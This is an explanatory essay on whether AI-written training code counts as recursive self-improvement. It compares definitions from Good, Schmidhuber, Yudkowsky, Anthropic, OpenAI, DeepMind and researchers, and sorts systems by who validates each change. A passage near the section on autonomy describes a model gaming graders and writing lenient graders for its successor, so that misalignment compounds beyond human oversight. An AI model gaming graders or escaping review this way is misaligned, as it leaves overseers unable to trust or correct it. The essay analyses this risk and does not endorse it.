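# Does AI-written training code count as recursive self-improvement?

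## What is being disputed

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps make still better AI. For decades, discussion of RSI was speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build. It became a regular news topic in 2026 because companies developing the most capable AI models had handed much of their programming to those models. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the phrase "erupted on social media" after Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its engineers' output. People who accept the same figures still disagree about whether RSI has begun, largely because they define it differently.

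Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to speed up the filter that removes duplicate pages from the next model's training text. She describes the problem to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs, tests and revises code over many steps toward a goal set by a person or another agent. The agent reads the existing files, rewrites two of them, runs the tests, fixes the one that fails and submits the change. The engineer reads the change and merges it into the code her colleagues share. Some weeks later the company trains its next model on text processed by the new filter, and that model may power the coding agent she uses the following year.

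### How a model is made

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Software produces the weights, and people and coding agents write that software.

The developer first gathers text, images and program code from the web, from licensed collections and from the output of other models. Code then downloads pages, extracts the readable text, removes duplicates and junk, and splits the rest into tokens, the short fragments that a model reads and writes. Other code sets the mix, such as how much mathematics to include relative to news.

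In pretraining, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program called the training loop compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. The loop can be short. Most of the code around it exists because the work runs on thousands of chips at once. That code divides the model among the chips, saves progress and restarts the run after a chip fails. Low-level routines called kernels carry out the arithmetic on each chip, and a small change to them can lower the cost of an entire run.

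In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely. Each task needs an environment, such as a copy of a software project with a bug in it, and a grader, such as a set of tests that pass once the bug is fixed. If the grader accepts bad answers, the model will learn to give them.

Developers evaluate the model throughout, using code that runs it on benchmarks and scores the results. They use the scores to decide which experiments to keep, but the scores do not alter the weights. The last step is serving, in which software runs the finished model for users, distributes requests among machines and handles errors.

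Training code is the software that produces a model's weights. It includes the data pipelines, the training loop, the reinforcement-learning environments and graders, and the kernels, but not evaluation or serving code. The line between training and serving code is not clear, because reinforcement learning needs the model to produce huge numbers of attempts, and developers often use serving software to generate them.

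Writing code is only part of building a frontier model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). A coding agent that writes all the code for a training run may have had no part in deciding that the run was worth doing.

### How much of the code AI writes

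Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview.

In that claim, "merged" code has passed the company's required checks and joined the shared codebase, in this case the code that goes to production. A script that a researcher runs once and deletes is not counted. "Attributed" code consists of lines that the company can trace to Claude using its records, which have gaps. The remaining lines, just under a fifth, are not all human work either, since some are in files that ordinary, non-AI tools generate automatically. Anthropic therefore considers its figure conservative. Its leaders have publicly said 90% or more, which is compatible with the measured share because their estimate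 also includes scripts and experimental code.

The more serious limitation for this dispute is that the 80% covers Anthropic's merged code in general, and Anthropic gives no separate share for training code. Two of its own examples show how wide the range of work is. In one, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours. In the other, Claude made an existing product more reliable by shipping more than 800 fixes that cut a class of errors in the API, the interface through which customers' software reaches the model. Counting lines also gives equal weight to a line that sets how fast a model learns and a line in an internal dashboard, and the count cannot by itself show how much faster model development has become.

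*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that multiple frontier developers report that AI generates a majority of their new code. It adds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, and that developers do not systematically report how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. So the share of AI-written code is the best-known number in this debate partly because companies publish so little else.

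How closely people check the code is less certain. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers must go through it line by line. Anthropic says its engineers are "directing and reviewing", but also that an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it can merge and that human review has become a bottleneck. Each line probably gets less human attention than it did in 2024, since by Anthropic's count the typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day.

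### Where the term comes from

The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines", and those machines could do the same. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

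In Good's argument, a machine designs a separate successor, as an engineer designs an engine, so no program has to rewrite itself. Later summaries blur this distinction. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, credit Good with the proposal that machines would be "smart enough to make themselves smarter", which suggests a machine that changes itself. Good's argument starts with a machine that is already better than every human designer. It leaves open what to call a weaker machine that does part of the design work under direction.

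Self-modification is central to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a problem solver that "rewrites any part of its own code" once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows of the environment, and the quantity it must maximise, typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

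$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's present state, which includes its code, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, $t$ is the present step and $T$ the last, and $E_{\mu}$ is the expected value under a probability distribution $\mu$ over the environment's possible responses. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove that each is worth making. It switches to new code only when it has proved that doing so now gives a higher $u$ than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. The rewrite may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

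Schmidhuber wanted to "eliminate the restrictive need for human effort", so his design combines self-modification with autonomy. The drawback is that the machine must skip any improvement it cannot prove. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that practical self-improving systems now use statistical estimates or benchmark results instead of such proofs to judge whether a change helped.

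Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, had by then introduced a third idea, "seed AI". In the mailing-list post *Re: seed AI* (1999), he claims the term as his own and defines it as an AI that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite it. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives a fuller account, defining a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Changes to such a system can raise its intelligence and so give it "an increased ability to originate new self-improvements". He contrasts this with human culture, where knowledge has grown at an accelerating rate while the brains that produce it have stayed much the same.

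In that 2002 paper, Yudkowsky also laid out stages in the division of labour between programmers and AI. One stage fits the present surprisingly well. In it, the AI has taken over a significant portion of the work, but the programmers' creativity still accounts for almost all of the overall progress. He kept these stages on a separate scale from the stages of recursion, which track whether the AI's improvements open up further improvements. Much of the present argument conflates the two scales.

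A coding agent that speeds up a data filter is editing software that will help train the developer's next model, but it doesn't change its own weights. It is therefore neither a Gödel machine nor a seed AI in the original sense. Because it works on a successor, it is closer to Good's machine that designs other machines, though it is far less capable than the one Good assumed.

### What the words leave open

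Leading developers also disagree about what RSI means, according to a September 2026 Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others require AI to pursue that improvement fully autonomously. The story quotes Elon Musk as saying that at his company xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", although he said the process was not yet fully automated. That would count as RSI under the first definition but not the second. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) contains the same ambiguity. It says that RSI "may already be underway", then relays a researcher's view that true self-improving systems are "right around the corner".

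Each part of the phrase is disputed. "Recursive" has a fairly exact meaning in computing. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that a recursive function takes its own output as an input. By analogy, an AI creates a better AI, which creates a still better one. But this definition leaves open how much of the input must come from the previous round, and whether each round must bring a larger improvement. A loop in which each round adds half as much as the one before is also recursive, even though its progress levels off.

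The word "self" is harder to define. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what precisely it refers to, and whether the engineer's data filter counts as self-improvement depends on the answer. If the self is the running system, the coding agent in the example did not improve itself, because it changed none of its own layers, which Zhang and colleagues use to sort self-improving systems: the prompt, the memory and stored skills, the weights, and the code that surrounds the model. If the self is the line of models, with each version helping to build the next, the example may well qualify. If the self is the whole company, including its staff and chips, self-improvement began long before coding agents, since companies have always used their products and profits to make better products.

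The word "improvement" leaves open what gets better and who decides. Zittrain asks how anyone knows what counts as "better", and suggests that refining the definition might become one of the tasks people give to each new AI. Getting better at a task also differs from getting better at making improvements. Yudkowsky illustrated this difference with the optimizing compiler, a standard tool that makes programs run faster. A compiler may improve a great deal of code without improving its own design. The faster data filter is hard to classify for the same reason, since it might free up computing time that goes into a more capable successor, or it might yield the same successor for less money.

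These gaps have led to four answers. Under the broad definition, any AI contribution to building better AI counts if the better AI can contribute in turn, so the merged filter is a small piece of RSI as long as it helps improve the next model. Under the autonomy definition, which Anthropic uses, the term applies only to AI that designs and develops its successor without human direction. The filter doesn't meet this definition because an engineer chose the problem and approved the result.

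Under the compounding definition, RSI is a loop in which each gain makes the next one larger or faster, so the size of the gains matters more than the engineer's presence. A stricter version also requires the loop to sustain itself. No single merged change could settle whether such a loop exists, because the evidence would have to come from the pace of progress over several generations of models. Under the purpose test, AI-written code counts toward RSI only if its function is to improve a later model's ability to do AI research, or to improve the process that builds that model. A faster filter for training data would count, and most of the 800 API fixes presumably would not, though the 80% figure includes both.

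## The view that any AI help in building the next model counts

By the broad definition, RSI began years ago, and the coding agents of 2026 are only doing more of it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, took this position in an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Developers have for years used models "in supportive roles for creating the next version of these models", he said, since people have the past generation write code for the systems that create the next one. A person who accepts this definition can still find RSI fairly unremarkable. Thickstun offered his account as a more grounded picture than the runaway superintelligence that people fear, and he said earlier attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems had brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

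Other wordings of the idea change what counts. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) defines RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors", which sets no further requirement for the successor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds the condition that the broad definition needs, describing AI that helps develop more capable systems "that can contribute to further advances".

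*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes RSI as AI "facilitating its own research & development process". The paper adds that the improved systems can then facilitate research "even more", which leans a little towards the compounding definition. It describes "(weak)" loops, with people still involved, as "arguably already at play".

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, reports "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems" and describes RSI as AI development "accelerated by AI". That description requires slightly more than a contribution, since an agent that wrote code exactly as fast and as well as the engineer it replaced would contribute without accelerating anything. Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) referred to "progress toward RSI" and to "full RSI",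 as if RSI were an endpoint. A job advertisement, OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, includes both the early stages and the endpoint, describing a team that builds systems to "accelerate and ultimately conduct high-quality research". The company seems to treat RSI as a matter of degree.

Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had done the same a year earlier. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025, he wrote that existing tools would help his company create better AI systems, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He conceded in the same sentence that this differed from "an AI system completely autonomously updating its own code". Fortune (2025) took him to mean researchers using AI to develop more capable AI.

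Even the people who find RSI in current practice qualify the term to distinguish it from a fuller form. Thickstun calls it "a kind of" RSI, Genewein and colleagues describe weak loops, OpenAI refers to early signs, and Altman refers to a larval version.

### The argument for counting everything

On this view, even a weak feedback loop counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). The agent's rewrite of the data filter affects the next model, which may in turn power the agent that proposes the next rewrite. The agent contributed to the next model if that model would have been worse, later or more expensive without the rewrite. Ken Huang's newsletter essay on Anthropic's report calls RSI "a concrete engineering claim about closing a feedback loop" and allows that the loop "may be weak, partial, and heavily supervised".

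The contribution need not be code, either. Genewein and colleagues sort recursive improvement into three mechanisms, which they compare to the ways human intelligence grew:

- In the "genetic" kind, AI produces better code and designs for the next generation, including chip designs. They call this the narrowest conception of RSI, and AI-written training code belongs here.
- The "memetic" kind works through data. A model spends computing time on a proof, a tool or a worked solution, and later models reuse the result or train on it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games while its design stayed fixed.
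- In the "cooperative" kind, agents specialise, and the group reinvests the resources that this frees. The authors are unsure how much this matters for AI, because present groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel.

On the broad definition, a count of AI-written lines of code leaves out part of what AI contributes. A model that scored web pages for the engineer's filter would have helped build its successor without writing any code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a random document from a pretraining dataset is "total garbage" and that developers need intelligent models to refine the data.

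On this view, human participation does not break the loop. The engineer could have refused the change, but something can be a cause even when it works through a person's decision. If she had rejected nine of the agent's proposals and merged the tenth, the merged change would still have come from the agent.

Human direction leaves the recursion intact, but it puts the word "self" in doubt. A farmer who breeds cattle for milk also runs a loop in which each generation produces a better one, but people don't say that the cattle improve themselves.

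Human involvement also shrinks gradually. Anthropic divides its own history into five stages. From 2021 to 2023, people building the first Claude wrote code and documents on their laptops, as at any technology company. From 2023 to 2025, they asked chatbots for short snippets and copied the output into their text editors. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes entire files. Today's agents also run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, dated "20XX?" and titled "Closing the loop", agents could build and train models themselves.

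Anthropic's output of code per engineer stayed flat through 2024, turned upward in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026, as models began to work alone for longer. People did not leave the process at either point. They moved from typing code to directing and reviewing the work, and much of the typing had gone before anyone called the result RSI. Anthropic, which described the continuum, keeps the term for the final stage and writes that "we are not there yet". It therefore does not accept the conclusion that supporters of the broad definition draw from the continuum.

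Proponents of this view infer that any later cut-off would be arbitrary. If RSI begins when AI does more than half the work, for example, the date depends on how work is measured. In OpenAI's research organisation, the total running time of agents was below total human labour until June 2026, and by mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By that measure, OpenAI crossed the line during the summer, though nobody has pointed to anything about how models are made that changed that day. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed at least one human intervention, so if only unaided work counts, OpenAI had not yet reached the halfway point.

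Percentage cut-offs do look arbitrary, but that doesn't make the whole range RSI. Starting from the first stage, the same reasoning would show that the last stage isn't RSI, because the first clearly wasn't and no single step makes the difference. Cut-offs also needn't be percentages. The autonomy definition, for example, draws its line roughly at whether the loop would keep going if the people left. The broad definition has a cut-off too, at the first AI contribution. On Anthropic's timeline, this probably falls in the chatbot years, when an engineer first pasted a generated snippet into training code. That cut-off is clear, but it comes so early that we learn very little from knowing that it has been crossed.

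### Compilers, chips and search engines

Critics can support this point with examples from older technology. Programmers often build a new version of a compiler with the previous version. Engineers design chips with software that runs on earlier chips. Search engine developers look up answers on the web while they write the next release. In each case, a tool helped build its successor, which then helped build the next one. If all of this is RSI, the term covers a large part of the history of computing and doesn't identify anything new about coding agents.

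Genewein and colleagues' examples of weak loops include neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs for a network and keeps the best, and automated tuning of training settings. They also include AI-assisted chip design, automatically generated sequences of training tasks, and learned simulations in which other systems can practise. Most of these techniques are older than coding agents.

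Requiring that the help come from AI would exclude compilers, but it would still include chip design with machine learning and modern search engines, which use machine learning to rank results. What counts as RSI would also then depend on what counts as AI, which is no easier to settle.

A better reply is that the improvement must feed back into the process that produced it. In Huang's version, the successor must be "better at the same kind of work" that produced it. An architecture search that finds a better image classifier fails this test, because the classifier cannot search for architectures. Chip-design software is a borderline case, because a faster chip lets the software try more layouts in a day but doesn't make it better at judging them. AlphaZero passes narrowly, because a stronger player generates better games for the next version to learn from, but only its play improves. A coding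 agent passes more broadly, because a model that is better at programming can help with different parts of training, such as rewriting a filter or finding out why a training job crashed.

The test therefore removes some entries from the DeepMind list but not others. It does show that a coding agent and a compiler differ in how much of the work of building a successor they can do. But this is a difference of degree, and the broad definition counts any contribution, however small.

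Some people would accept the consequence. Karpathy, asked how to chart progress towards human-level AI, said he was tempted to reject the question because he sees AI as "an extension of computing". He expects "an autonomy slider" across the economy, with AI taking over most of the work in a job while people supervise, and he describes superintelligence as a continuation of the same automation. Someone with this outlook would expect continuity between compilers and coding agents. Huang concludes that, once the loop exists, the useful question is which parts of AI research still need people and how quickly those parts are shrinking.

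That seems the most honest defence, but it concedes a lot. If any contribution counts, RSI had already begun when Claude wrote a few percent of Anthropic's merged code, and the rise to more than 80% didn't change that. People who argue about the 80% figure want to know whether it matters. The broad definition can't settle that without an added measure of how strong the loop is, and the answer would then come from the measure.

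*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that companies took advantage of the term's sudden prominence, and quotes a technology analyst who said the latest huge seed funding rounds went to startups focused on it. The article also says many observers stressed how far agents that answer engineers' requests are from agents that manage the whole endeavour. Under the broad definition, a startup whose agents only answer engineers' requests can truthfully advertise RSI, but investors may think its agents manage the whole endeavour.

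### Whose self is improving?

The other main objection is that no "self" is being improved, since the model that writes the filter is not the model that benefits. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates two meanings on this basis. In "hard RSI", an AI creates a new version of itself with "exactly the same memories and goals" that uses computing power or data more efficiently. In "easy RSI", AIs replace human researchers and develop "other, better AI". The data filter doesn't meet even the easy definition, because AI has not replaced the engineer.

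News coverage tends to treat AI systems improving themselves and AI systems building their successors as the same thing. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) explains RSI as a process in which AI systems "build, test and improve themselves", and a few lines later describes a feedback loop in which they create more sophisticated successors.

Genewein and colleagues answer the objection in a footnote. They use "self" in "a purely structural way" to mean that the process of improvement refers back to itself, and one could equally call it "recursive auto-improvement". Each call of a recursive function is likewise a separate run, and nobody expects one run to persist through all the others. AI research produces AI, which does AI research, whether or not any particular system survives each round. This is a sound reply to the charge that the term makes no sense,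 but it means dropping any suggestion, which the word "self" easily carries, that the successor shares its predecessor's memories or goals.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" is for a different reason. He quotes a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". He argues that something has to generate that signal, and something has to change it when it goes wrong. Where we draw the boundary of a system therefore affects what we think the system can do. His question lets us compare candidates for the "self" by whether each one includes whatever decides that a change was an improvement.

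**One set of weights** is the narrowest candidate for the "self" in self-improvement. The best apparent case is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI says helped to engineer itself. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI writes that Codex was accelerating the company's research projects and praises the abilities of "early versions" of the new model. If an early version helped to shape a later one, the two had different weights, so the improvement occurred across a short series of models. Either way, the tests and people that judged the changes were outside the weights.

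**A model lineage** is probably what most speakers have in mind. In Anthropic's last stage, future versions of Claude are "continuously improved by Claude itself", and Musk similarly remarked that each model is built by the one before it. This fits everyday speech, in which a name can stay in use after everything it first referred to is gone. But a company chooses its products' names and could give an old name to a model with a new design and new training data. Some of the judging happens inside the lineage, as when a Claude model reviews code, but the people who choose which results to trust are outside it.

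**The model with its harness** best fits the ordinary sense of a self, because it can change itself. An agent that rewrites its own tools or stored notes works differently the same day, without a training run. Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop*, a self-published and rather breathless account, describes the coding tool Claude Code as "largely writing itself" by January 2026, with each bug fix speeding up the next. If measurements confirmed this, it would be self-improvement on this reading. But a better harness doesn't change the weights, so this reading fits training code less well than it fits the agent's own tools.

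If the self is **the company with its models**, it includes everything, even the staff who set priorities and the evaluations they rely on. OpenAI's figures for its whole research organisation describe a self of this size. By this definition, the engineer's filter is self-improvement, and no important part of the process falls outside the self. But profits count too. Altman lists another self-reinforcing loop, in which the economic value of AI pays for the infrastructure to run more of it.

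Salvaggio's argument also suggests that AI systems may improve less well the more closed their loop is to outside input. He points out that today's agents are many instances of the same training, while recursion needs varied input, and he compares a fully closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If he is right, the engineer still matters because she brings in variety that the agents cannot yet supply for one another, and the systems that best fit the word "self" would be the least likely to keep improving for long.

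### When one company's model helps to train another's

Suppose the engineer's company rents its coding agent from a competitor. The agent rewrites the filter as before, and the next model is better as a result. AI has helped make better AI, but it is hard to say that anything has improved itself. The table compares this case with the original one and with a case where an agent edits its own tools.

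| What the "self" is | Agent improves the filter for its developer's next model | Agent improves its own tools | Agent improves a competitor's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | No | No | No |
| A model lineage | Yes | Only if a better next model results | No |
| The model with its harness | Once the next model runs the agent | Yes | No |
| The company with its models | Yes | Yes | Only through the fee it earns |
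| AI in general (the structural reading) | Yes | Yes, if the tools serve AI research | Yes |

If the competitor's engineers later use the new model to build theirs, the two companies form a loop in which each one's models help improve the other's. This still seems to be recursive improvement, even though the models have different owners. Genewein and colleagues' account of data-driven improvement supports this view, since it covers any data that "the same agent or others" can reuse. On that account, a developer that trains on public web pages written partly by another company's model is part of the loop, perhaps without knowing it.

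So the broad definition works best if the "self" is AI development as a whole. That reading is consistent, but it fits poorly with the usual question of whether Anthropic or OpenAI has reached RSI. OpenAI wants developers, itself included, to be required to publicly track their progress toward RSI. Figures that each company gathers about its own models would miss help from other companies' models. For example, a startup could have a rented agent write nearly all the code for its first model, and it would have no earlier model of its own to credit.

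## The view that only autonomous development counts

The autonomy definition of RSI excludes both the engineer's data filter and the startup's rented agent. Anthropic reserves the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Axios quotes its co-founder Jack Clark imagining each Claude building the next "without human involvement".

The two wordings mean different things. In Anthropic's description of a future with full RSI, people no longer design the models, but they still oversee and verify the output of a "virtual lab" that AI systems run, and the supply of computing power determines the pace. Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, says in *RSI Is the New AGI* that the classic definition is "that there are no humans needed". A loop that doesn't need people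 may still include some, so her version depends on whether the loop would continue without them.

The researcher Yang told Der Spiegel that AI-written code that people check is not yet genuine RSI, for two reasons. First, people still choose which part of the code to improve, whereas a truly self-learning system, told only to develop a superintelligence, would work out the smaller tasks itself. Second, AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results.

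Richard Socher, whose startup Recursive Superintelligence launched in 2026 with $650 million, told TechCrunch that RSI means the whole process of "ideation, implementation, and validation of research ideas would be automatic". In the filter example, the agent implemented the change, but the engineer had the idea and approved the result. According to NDTV's account of the interview, Socher thinks that asking one AI to improve another is just improvement, not RSI. Taken literally, that would exclude Good's machine, which designs a separate successor, so he probably objects to a human making the request.

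Socher gave his reason for optimism in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026): "AI is code, and AI can code." That is a good argument for automating implementation, but a weaker one for automating the other two parts, choosing a research question and deciding whether to believe an answer, because they are not mainly programming. He also has a commercial reason to set a high standard, because his company exists to meet it.

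Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, sets an even stricter requirement. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he says a system can recursively self-improve only if it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. He calls the idea that AI will start generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense" and points out that evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have refined systems through feedback for decades.

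Bentley's hardware condition seems too strong as a definition. Human researchers have improved AI enormously using chips that other firms designed and manufactured, and they still get credit for those improvements. An AI that designed every successor on purchased chips would have taken over their job. But relying on others for hardware would limit how far such a system could get, since it would still have to wait for factories and power stations.

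### Who validates each change

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, gives the most developed technical version of this view. It sorts self-improving systems along two axes.

The first axis is what the system improves. In 393 of the papers, the system improves its behaviour while in use, for instance by revising an answer or rewriting its own harness. In 340, it improves its weights by training on data or rewards it generated. Another 318 papers concern the evaluator, the mechanism that determines what counts as better, and 139 concern systems that do AI research. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

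The second axis is who validates the improvement, and it has three positions:

- With a **human in the loop**, a person reviews each change. The survey puts AI-assisted coding here, and the engineer who reads and merges the new filter fits the description.
- With a **human on the loop**, an automatic signal such as a test suite or a reward model judges the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. The filter would move here if the agent's changes merged whenever the tests passed and the engineer looked only at weekly results.
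- In a **closed loop**, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements, and no person reviews them.

The share of code that AI writes does not affect this placement. If Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from 80% to 100% and a person still reviewed each change, the work would stay in the first row. It could move to the second row without any rise in that share if Anthropic stopped asking people to review changes. This is the main reason people who hold the autonomy definition are not persuaded by the 80% figure.

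Nearly all the work in the survey has a human on the loop. An experiment that Live Science describes probably does too. A system called A-Evolve-Training had the task of improving a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques, used the results to change its next experiments, and modestly raised the model's benchmark performance. The system directed much of its own work, but it didn't choose the task.

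The survey is a better guide to what researchers publish than to what companies do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can see the leading developers' internal practices only through what those developers release. The sorting also relied largely on keyword rules, and only one annotator checked it.

### Changing the yardstick

Chen and colleagues do not consider closing the loop enough for what they call open-ended RSI. They distinguish it from "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. Suppose the agent works on the filter by itself, and its only measure of success is how quickly the filter produces the same output. It will speed up the filter until it can find no more time to save, then stop. The measure gives it no reason to consider whether duplicates should be removed from the training text at all.

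An open-ended system would also change the criteria for improvement or the process that produces it, with no fixed external standard, so it could continue after reaching the limit of any one measure. It would be much harder to check, because a rising score means little if the system can rewrite the scoring. The authors think the safety stakes are concentrated in closed loops like this, where the system modifies its own evaluators.

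Others define the recursive step without giving the agent control of the criteria. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an agent that learns from its past attempts at a task. In an ordinary improvement, the agent revises the rule that selects which attempts it trains on, so that it sees more corrected examples of a mistake it keeps making. In the recursive version, it revises its procedure for changing such rules. The objective and the standard for accepting a change stay fixed in both. Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, takes a middle position, in which the test gets harder in later rounds but remains independent of the agent.

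The requirement that a system change its own evaluation criteria is separate from autonomy. A system that designed every successor alone, but judged each one against benchmarks that people had fixed years earlier, would meet Anthropic's definition. Chen and colleagues would presumably class it as closed-loop but bounded. Their definition of RSI arguably excludes even the Gödel machine, which judges every rewrite by a quantity that its makers gave it at the start. That is stricter than most people need, though the definition does explain why a system with a fixed test might run out of improvements.

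### A scale with five levels

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by Duan and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, replaces the single threshold with five levels. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes them. At the lowest level, an AI carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At the next, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. Further up, it also determines what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment. At the top, it keeps refining the methods it uses to improve.

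The paper's second requirement, which applies at every level, is that an improvement must outlast the task that produced it and successor systems must inherit it. A chatbot that corrects one answer doesn't meet this requirement. The engineer's filter does, because the merged code stays in place and the next model trains on its output, but the filter would rank low for autonomy.

A scale of this kind partly accepts the broad definition, because it includes systems that people still mostly direct. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents, shows how researchers may use such a scale. It places its own improvement loop at the first three levels and makes no claim to the fifth. That is more informative than simply claiming RSI, but only if people quote the level along with the term, which headlines rarely do.

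### Why the line might belong at autonomy

The best reason for this definition is that the dangers people first associated with RSI depend on nobody outside the loop choosing or checking the changes. For example, a model might learn to satisfy graders without solving the tasks, then write graders for its successor that accept the same trick. An engineer who reads those graders has a chance to notice. If only the model checks them, the fault passes to the successor, which writes the graders for the model after that. Anthropic says that under full RSI, misalignment could compound in this way as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood" until people lose control.

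The loop's speed also depends on people, because when it has to wait for someone to choose an experiment or approve a change, it goes no faster than that person. Once nobody has to do either, only computing power and the efficiency of the methods limit it. Genewein and colleagues hold the broad definition, but they think recursive improvement could become explosive particularly if systems can improve themselves "*fully autonomously*" across a wide range of abilities.

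If the term applied as soon as an editor's autocomplete finished a line of training code, nobody could use it to mark when those checks have gone. It also wouldn't suit the decisions that people want to discuss. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to analyse how one party should choose whether to initiate RSI when another faces the same choice. The question makes sense only if a company has not yet started RSI and could decline to start it.

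Supporters of the broad definition can reply that adding an adjective is enough to distinguish the autonomous case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recursive improvement as a process that can involve people, agents and automated tests together, and uses "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for the stronger case. This works well in a technical paper. The two sides would then agree about the facts and disagree only about which process to call "recursive self-improvement", but that choice still matters because the public hears the term without the adjective.

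### Fast progress with people still in charge

The autonomy definition could lead people to watch for the wrong event. Anthropic's essay says we are probably heading toward a scenario in which AI does most of the development work while people continue to set research directions and judge results. This scenario would not be RSI on Anthropic's definition, but a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and a government could use the same productivity to surveil whole populations.

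Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, gives a rough idea of how much could happen first. If people do a fraction $h$ of the work and AI makes the rest $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If people keep 5% of the work, in line with Anthropic's suggestion that direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work, and AI does the rest 10 times faster, development as a whole goes about 7 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 20 times. These numbers are illustrative and ignore limits on computing power. But a 20-fold speedup under human direction would be an enormous change, and under the autonomy definition it would count as "not RSI", just like the chatbot years.

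The same formula also supports the view that only autonomous development counts. The ceiling disappears when $h$ falls to zero, so the last few percent of human work matter far more than their share suggests. Supporters can add that a definition of RSI need not cover everything worth worrying about, and that rapid acceleration can be dangerous without being RSI. This answer seems right, but it fails if people treat "we have not reached RSI" as reassurance about the pace of progress.

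### How absent must people be?

Taken literally, "no human involvement" may never be true, because people will build the power stations, pay for the chips and own the company. Even Yang's truly self-learning system starts with an instruction from someone. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the five-level paper describes a gradual handover, so "there may never be an obvious 'last' model built by humans".

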